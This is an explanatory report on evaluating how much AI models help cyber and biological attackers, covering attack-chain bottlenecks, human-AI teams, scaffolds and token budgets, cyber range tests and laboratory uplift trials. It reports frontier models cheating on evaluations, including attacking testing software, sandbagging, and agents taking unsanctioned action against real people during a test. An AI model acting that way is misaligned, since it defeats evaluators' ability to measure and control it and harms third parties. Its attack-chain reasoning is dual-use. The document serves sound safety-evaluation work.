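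For the third step, it helps to separate kinds of *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people rarely put into words. The threat-actor taxonomy does this with a distinction from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge is "weak", meaning someone could write it down, so a model might supply it. Some is bodily, like a steady hand with a pipette, and some belongs to a group that has worked together for years. Access also matters, because although the gang does most of its work at a keyboard, collecting the money requires someone who controls an account and can turn the payment into something spendable.

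To find bottlenecks, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, combined records of real attacks with experts' estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes. An assessor shouldn't assume that similar attacks have the same bottlenecks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied figures for each step from a ransomware model to the takeover of a corporate network, but they acknowledge that the decisive stages differ. When they varied only the figures for moving between computers and for getting data out, the chance of a complete takeover ranged from about 5% to about 12%.

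The unit then follows from what the bottleneck needs.

| What the bottleneck depends on | Smallest sufficient unit |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that someone could write down | Model |
| Using software, retrying, working for hours | Scaffolded system |
| A person's hands, judgement or access | Human-model team |
| Premises, suppliers, or several specialists | Organisation |

If the gang's bottleneck is spreading through the network, testing a scaffolded system is enough. If the bottleneck is collecting the money, the test has to cover the whole gang, and a hacking test would reveal little about how much AI helps. The unit should be as small as possible, because every addition makes the test slower and the result noisier. But if it leaves out something the bottleneck depends on, it can pass the test even though the real attack would fail.

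### A chain with invented numbers

In an invented example, an attack has three steps, with a 50%, 5% and 50% chance of success. All three have to succeed, so the chance of completing the attack is the product, 1.25%.

| Change | Calculation | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 1.25% |
| First step rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.25% |
| Second step rises to 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 2.5% |
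| First and third steps rise to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 4.05% |
| Second step rises to 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 15% |

A 5-point gain on the second step raises the attack's chance of success more than a 40-point gain on the first. Because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, going from 0.05 to 0.10 on the second step doubles the attack's chance of success, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first multiplies it by 1.8. The second step also has more room for improvement. Perfecting it would multiply the attack's chance of success by 20, while perfecting the first would only double it.

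Gains on steps other than the bottleneck still add up, as the fourth row shows. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this argument to ESM3, a biological model, and judges that the model could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. That judgement is subjective, but the arithmetic is sound, so an assessor who tests the bottleneck first should still check whether several other steps have become easier at once.

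The bottleneck can also move. Once the second step succeeds 60% of the time, the other two steps are the weakest. If the second step was finding a software flaw and the third is laboratory work, the right unit changes from a scaffolded system to a human-model team.

### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the figures for each step gives the exact chance of completing them all when each figure is the chance of success among attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Testing each step on different people and multiplying the averages is easier, but it assumes that the steps are independent, so that people who succeed at one are no more likely than anyone else to succeed at the next.

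That assumption fails when attackers differ in skill. Suppose 5% of attackers are experts who succeed at everything. The other 95% always fail the second step, but they succeed at the first and third often enough to keep the average success rate for each of those steps at 0.5. The three averages are the same as before, but 5% of attackers now complete the attack, which is four times the 1.25% obtained by multiplying the averages.

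Anterola and colleagues neglect this correlation in their cyber model. In their biological model they set the chances separately for each skill level, so that a team's general laboratory competence affects the chances at every stage. The biological model's approach is better, which is another reason to name the actor first. The most direct remedy is to have the same participants attempt the whole chain in order, although that costs more.

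Single-attempt figures also leave out retries. Someone who can make ten independent attempts at the 0.05 step has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the whole attack's chance of success to about 10%. A step with a low success rate is therefore less of a bottleneck if attackers can repeat it easily and quietly than if the first failure alerts the police. Patience also limits retries. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that roughly half of would-be bioterrorists would give up with each doubling of the time required.

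### Many novices against few experts

The length of a chain also affects which attackers an assessor should worry about. Suppose 100 experts succeed at each step 80% of the time and 10,000 novices succeed 40% of the time (again invented numbers, with independent steps). About 17 experts and 7 novices would complete an eight-step attack, while about 33 experts and 102 novices would complete a five-step one. Each extra step halves the number of successful novices relative to successful experts, so the longer the chain, the larger the share of successful attackers who are experts.

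Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, derived a more general form of this result for biological attacks. In their model, when an attack takes many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. AI that removes steps could therefore change which people the test should include.

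Righetti estimates the threat from an individual or a group of up to five people trying to start an epidemic. He compares the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helps with planning. The last column below is the product of his central estimates for the number of people, their success rate in the laboratory and the share who would try each year. It leaves out the chance that someone stops them.

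| Group | People worldwide | Success in the laboratory | Capable people who would try, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.9, rising to 1.8 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.6, rising to 13.2 |
| Everyone else with enough money | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.2, rising to 4.0 |

Without AI, the PhDs are the largest source of danger, but with it the graduates outnumber them by about seven to one. On these figures, the people to test are graduates working with the model. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of people who would try doubles in the two less-trained groups. The estimates of intent are the weakest part of the calculation, and if intent in those two groups were a tenth of what he assumes, the PhDs would again be the main concern. With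 AI, his estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a plausible range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure.

### When an agent's score is a floor for the team

Running an agent unattended is much cheaper than recruiting people, so it would be useful to know when the agent's score can substitute for a team's. If a person can hand the whole task to an agent without any loss, the team's best attainable result is at least as good as the agent's, because the person can always choose to hand it over. In the notation, the best attainable V(h, m, s) is at least V(no person, m, s). The argument doesn't cover the average team, which may use the agent badly. It also depends on four premises that often fail.

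The floor holds only if the attacker has access to the same model, scaffold and budget as the tester. Murray and colleagues assume complete access, because attackers might get around a model's safeguards or modify one that anyone can download. That is too pessimistic for a model that only vetted customers can use. Anterola and colleagues instead scale expected harm according to how a company releases the model, though they admit their scaling factors are guesses. Restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can hand the task to the system, but the floor still holds for anyone who gets access.

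The agent must also comply with the request, and the public version may refuse tasks that the tested version performed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, refusals can be a weaker safeguard for agents than for chatbots because scaffolding can elicit help that the model alone would withhold.

Someone has to set the agent up, pay for it and describe the job. In a test, specialists do all of this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents have to interpret vague instructions, so users who delegate a task also delegate many decisions about how to do it. A novice who can't describe the goal properly may end up with an agent that does the wrong job well. However, Ju and Aral (2025) note in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that delegating to AI involves fewer interpersonal burdens than delegating to a colleague. An attacker who uses an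 agent also avoids the risk that an accomplice will talk.

Finally, the person has to know when to leave the work to the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports experiments in which people were much more likely to hand decisions to an AI when they believed it would be accurate, while their knowledge of AI made no reliable difference. Someone who underrates an agent will therefore keep work that it would have done better. This matters less when results are easy to check, such as whether a stolen password works.

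When all four premises hold and the whole task takes place on a computer, the agent's result on its own is a lower bound on what a human-model team can do. Many attacks on computer networks fit this description. If an agent breaks into seven out of ten test networks unattended, a person with the same set-up can expect to do about as well on similar networks by starting the agent and leaving it alone, and an assessor can establish this without running a trial with novices.

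For physical work, the success rate of an agent working alone is a useless lower bound on a team's success rate. An agent that can't handle equipment completes 0% of a laboratory procedure, so we learn only that a team will succeed at least 0% of the time. A high score on written questions about the procedure doesn't raise this bound, though it can be evidence about one step of the chain. This would change if the scaffold included a robotic laboratory or if the agent could hire someone to do the work.

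An agent's score doesn't set an upper limit on what it could do with a person's help. The agent may fail at an attack because a website sends a code to a phone, but a person could read that code out in ten seconds.

### How human-AI teams perform in experiments

Research on ordinary tasks suggests that people often fall below this floor. The main starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but trailed the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

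In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than their better member by 0.27, but in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, though the advantage in creation tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

The balance of ability mattered more. Combinations beat both members by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI alone, and trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

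| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. The people judging hotel reviews could simply accept the AI's answers, which is the option the delegation argument relies on, but they didn't do so often enough. They would have scored four points more by accepting every one.

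Applying the average directly to attackers would be a mistake. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the work into sub-tasks in advance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in its later studies, from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The loss has therefore persisted with newer AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies. Combinations did better when people and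 AI handled different sub-tasks, but that comparison was exploratory and can't establish the cause. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

A conversation may work better than a single piece of advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the models couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying answers. This is good evidence that a team can beat its better member when the AI is the stronger one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people have much less to add to a model that answers nearly everything correctly.

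Current models outperform most people on many of the tasks used in safety testing, and when the model is the stronger partner, human-AI teams have usually done worse than the model alone. Safety tests have produced similar results. Novices using a model have scored lower than the model alone on biology questions, and unattended agents have outscored most assisted teams on cyber challenges. But this research can't be used to predict how a team will do at physical work, because the 2024 meta-analysis included only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone. That excludes any task that needs both a model's knowledge and a person's hands.

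### Common errors

Testers often test the easy step in an attack. Anterola and colleagues found that most biological tests cover the early stages, where the barrier is mainly information. The later stages with the worst potential consequences have no agreed test. In cybersecurity, Rodriguez and colleagues found that much of the attention went to exploiting flaws, and that tests often overlooked gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. In the invented chain, a tester who measured only the first step would report that success rose from 50% to 90%, although the chance of completing the attack rose by only one percentage point.

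Another error is to assume an average user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Suppose a trial compares 100 people using a model with 100 people working without it, and ten people in each group have studied biology. One person succeeds without the model and three succeed with it, all of them among those who have studied biology. The overall success rate rises from 1% to 3%, but the rate among those with biology training rises from 10% to 30%. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they would justify a second trial with more such people. Selecting participants by degree may still miss those who would get the most out of a model, since Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI was only moderately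 correlated with skill at working alone.

Adding a human can also lower an AI's score. The people judging hotel reviews made the AI's results worse, and AI can do the same to people. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed data from 1,621 people, some of whom received fixed AI advice with no chance to discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. An assessor therefore can't calculate a team's result from the human's and the AI's solo scores. If a tested team scores lower than the agent alone, that result applies to those users and the way they worked. An attacker who can let the agent work without intervening may still match the agent's score.

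## Measuring a model together with its scaffold

When an attack takes place entirely on a computer, an unattended agent's score can be used as a proxy for an attacker's. But the score depends on the scaffold and the test conditions as well as the model, and changing any of them can move it across a threshold.

### Six settings to fix and report

| Setting | What to report | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
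| Tools | Scaffold and version, every tool, hardware, internet access | Better tools usually raise it, sometimes by a lot |
| Budget | Tokens, money and hours per attempt | A bigger budget raises it until the gains run out |
| Attempts | Runs per task, answers per run, and whether the agent learns if an answer is right | Counting any success among several tries raises it |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were on | Refusals lower it |
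| Starting access | Passwords, source code, position in the network | A head start removes steps |
| Human help | Every intervention and its purpose | Hints raise it |

The best recent evidence on tools is a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine and let it issue commands one at a time, with no tool menu or supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the break-in. The model in 15th place matched Mythos once Booz Allen gave it an attack *harness* (another word for a scaffold). An assessor relying on the first ranking would have treated that model as one of the less dangerous. This is a single case, though, and a harness built for attacks may contain a good deal of its makers' expertise, so a general-purpose scaffold might have helped less.

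Earlier evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The report compares the best agents on a software engineering benchmark with the best models in a minimal scaffold. In late 2024, scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy. The comparison also doesn't always hold the model fixed, because the best agent may use different weights from the best minimally scaffolded model.

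Testers often set the budget as a number of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. To isolate the budget's effect, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one simple scaffold with far more tokens than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
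| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

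Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to agents' success rate on hacking tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

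Extra spending doesn't always raise scores much. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) doubled the spending cap for one model on a set of hacking challenges, from $2.10 to $4.20 per task, and its score rose by only 0.9 points. The uncertainty interval ran from −4.9 to +6.9, so a moderate gain is still possible. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents on harder tasks used extra tokens to refine their first strategy instead of finding a better one. Under a sensible rule in a research note from METR (2026), a raw score is enough when more spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to account for spending when the returns are high.

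The number of attempts can matter as much as the budget. An agent that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five, so either figure could describe the same agent. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit multiple answers within a run, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9.3 points when agents got no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker trying to get into a computer, who usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, but not for someone who must wait weeks for a laboratory result.

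A more capable model can score lower than a less capable one if it refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra, the more capable model, refused 91.5% of cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To find out what a capable attacker could do, AISI switches off developers' cyber filters and allows internet access. These conditions also carry a risk. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in such a test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

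The access a model starts with determines how much of the attack a test covers. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Mythos took control of the network on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee login. Without the login, Mythos still succeeded, but every other model failed. A human hint at a dead end also reduces what the test covers, because it removes a step the model would have had to work out. The result then describes a human-model team instead of a model and its scaffold.

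*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable tools, reports its test conditions well. Every model runs in the same named scaffold, with one specified graphics processor, 10 hours, 5 million tokens and monitored internet access. The study also explains how it counts tokens. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and a token reread from a cache counts a tenth as much as a new one. This matters because a run with 1 million output tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 10 million cached ones would total 5 million by this method, but 13 million if every token counted equally.

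### How long a task an agent can complete

AISI's *cyber time horizons* show how much results depend on these settings. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against task length. The *80%-reliability horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed 80% of the time.

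According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent worked. The figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's set, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses.

AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens for two reasons. It wanted to compare models released at different times, and without the cap, newer models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that, because of the cap and its simple scaffold, its results understate what the models can do.

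The cap affects long tasks the most, because the computing an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A task that takes an expert an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the cap on its shorter tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task in the set AISI described in May 2026 was 12 hours.

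AISI has also had to revise its estimate of how fast the horizon is growing:

- In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months.
- In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model moved this to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months.
- Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.
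- With 50 million tokens per task, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. If 4.7 months were the right figure for those models at the lower budget, the doubling time at the higher one would be about 2.9 months.

The trend is steeper at the higher budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A fixed token cap is reasonable for comparing models, but it hides some of the progress and is the wrong setting for deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold.

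One model name may cover more than one set of weights. AISI received a second version of Mythos Preview after publishing its first results. The new version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A test report should therefore include the exact version as well as the six settings.

### A test on a hardened network

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which had weak defences, and its designers planted no route in. The agents started with a machine connected to the network but no login for it. They received no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research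 systems.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published the results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports them.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

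An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its median run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in the time-horizon work, so a test with that cap would probably have recorded a failure. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so this result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds.

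AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public products. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to alarms. It was also small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.

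The lack of defenders matters partly because the attacks took so long. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of spotting and removing the intruder. A 15.4-hour attack would go undetected about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. Both models succeeded in every completed run without a security team, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to finish against this one. A real team's chance of detecting an attack is unknown, and an agent might behave more cautiously if it knew someone was watching.

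The setup error was a network fault that let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which in effect removed the first step of the attack AISI intended. If an agent would have managed that step half the time, its success rate for the whole attack would be about half the measured rate. The remaining steps were still hard, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Real networks contain unplanned faults too, but the test can't show how often the models would have got through the outer defences as designed.

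Other conditions may have held the models back. Zorz reports AISI's view that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The success rates are therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do with the same models on this network, from this starting position. They are neither a lower nor an upper bound for a network with active defenders.

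### One assessment, months of better scaffolds

A developer usually makes its main assessment before release, but people keep building better scaffolds for the same weights for months afterwards. Computing also gets cheaper, so a small group may later be able to afford an amount that only a large company could afford at release. *The Inference Gap* argues that AI laws and company policies wrongly assume that training fixes a model's capability, when the same weights can do much more with more computing at the time of use. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes that testers publish performance at a range of computing budgets and that safety frameworks account for realistic heavy use.

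Forecasting from smaller tests would help somewhat. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, while the full test needed 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict, and these may well include a dangerous one.

One remedy is to leave a safety margin by acting before the test result reaches the real threshold. Suppose a company retests every six months and sets its threshold at an 80%-reliability horizon of 8 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will double 6 ÷ 4.7 = 1.28 times between tests, growing by a factor of 2^1.28, or about 2.4. The company should therefore act when a test shows a horizon of 8 ÷ 2.4, or about 3.3 hours.

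| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Act at a horizon of |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours |
| 2.9 months | about 4 times | about 2 hours |

A margin requires no extra testing, but it makes the company add safeguards earlier, sometimes for a model that would never have reached the threshold. Its main weakness is the forecast, because AISI's doubling time comes from a series of new models in the same simple scaffold, whereas the company needs to know how much *one* model will gain from better scaffolds. Those gains could come more slowly, or in a single jump, as they did when Booz Allen added its harness.

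A margin also can't make up for testing with too small a token budget. AISI's figure of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens would be safely below the 3.3-hour line, but its figure of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is far above the threshold itself. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

Testing with the best known scaffold and a large budget deals with this problem directly. In AISI's tests at up to 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Paying specialists to find or build the scaffold and adapt it to the model probably costs more. However, the best known scaffold may not be the best one in use, since attackers don't publish theirs, and it will be out of date within months. Changing the scaffold also makes results harder to compare over time. Testers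 can avoid this by running a simple fixed scaffold as well.

The third remedy is to retest when something relevant changes. The trigger could be a new version of the model, a large fall in the price of computing, or a public scaffold that raises scores on a related benchmark by an agreed amount. Testers then measure the effect of the change instead of forecasting it, but they need continued access to the model, and somebody has to watch for triggers. When a better scaffold arrives, the old verdict is also wrong until the retest is finished. AISI has released a tool that could reduce the cost of retesting by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

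For a model that a company runs on its own servers, the best choice is probably to test with the best scaffold, retest when set triggers occur, and use a margin only to cover the time between tests. The company can tighten its safeguards if a retest goes badly. It can't do that once anyone can download the weights, so the margin has to cover all later improvement, and nobody can work out from published doubling times how large that improvement will be.

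### Scores that mislead

A low score can come from weak elicitation, and the simplest check is whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's hacking tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened by 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it.

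A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In tests of models released up to October 2025, AISI found that some could sandbag when told to, but it saw no evidence of them doing so unprompted. A larger budget would not necessarily reveal the ability of a model that was sandbagging, so anyone who argues that a model is safe because it scored low also needs evidence that it wasn't sandbagging.

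AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs according to The Decoder. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

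How testers score cheating can matter more than any other choice. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested before with the same scaffold. R&D World reports the three resulting estimates of the model's 50%-reliability horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
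| Discard the run | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test. Discarding the runs meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

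High scores become uninformative when a benchmark is nearly saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on two groups of shorter tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. A perfect score can still show that a model has crossed a threshold within the benchmark's range, but not how far the model exceeds it. Harder tests may also saturate quickly. AISI and its partners spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

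## Measuring what people can do with a model in biology

An agent that works only on a computer can't grow cells, so a test of physical work in biology has to include people. The usual method is an *uplift trial*, a randomised comparison of people working with and without AI models. These trials are slow and expensive, and a headline such as "no significant uplift" is hard to interpret without knowing the trial's design.

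### What each design choice does to the result

| Choice | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants' skill | Uplift is hard to detect if almost nobody, or almost everybody, succeeds without AI |
| Baseline | More help for the comparison group usually lowers it |
| Models | A choice of several models probably raises it |
| Refusals | Working safeguards lower it |
| Training in using AI | More practice probably raises it |
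| Duration | Can push it either way |
| Endpoint | Written answers have shown more uplift than finished laboratory work |
| Blinding | Graders who can guess the group may bias it either way |
| Sample size | A small trial gives an imprecise estimate |

Participants' skill affects how much improvement a trial can detect. Biologists who succeed 90% of the time without AI can gain at most 10 percentage points. If 1% of beginners succeed without AI and a model triples that rate, a trial with 50 people per group would probably miss the effect. Participants' skill also has to match the threshold being assessed. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices with a relevant technical background, so a trial that recruits philosophy students measures something slightly different.

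Participants in a comparison group with internet search may also want to post questions on a forum, where other people could give them some of the help a model would. Banning this in both groups makes the model's effect easier to isolate, but it probably makes the model look more useful than it would be to an attacker who can ask other people. Giving participants several models at once is realistic, since people can check one against another, but researchers then can't attribute the result to a particular model.

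Refusals lower scores here, as they do in tests of agents, and can be the main difference between two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Trials of the two could lead assessors to opposite conclusions about the same weights.

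The effect of a trial's length is hard to predict. In a two-day trial, a model might help mainly by saving people reading time, and a comparison group could catch up if it had two months. But if the task takes two months, a two-day trial will find no successes in either group.

The endpoint is the result that counts as success. A finished sample is closest to the real danger, but few novices produce one. A written plan is easier to collect and lets graders score every participant, though it leaves out the physical work. Participants always know whether they have AI, but graders can be blinded to this. Blinding is easier with a tube of cells, which looks the same whoever grew it, than with text, because text written with a model often has a recognisable style.

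### The first trials, in 2024

Two early trials assessed written plans. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. The models made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. However, participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

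In the same year, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet and a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

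### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the largest public laboratory trial so far, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind behind chatbots). Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

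The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences, about a third other sciences or engineering, and the rest came from the humanities and other fields. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They could try as often as they liked.

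The 76 people in the comparison group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. They could read forums but not post on them. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples, and the scientists who assessed them didn't know which group each had come from.

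The figures for individual tasks come partly from a plain-language summary by Active Site.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

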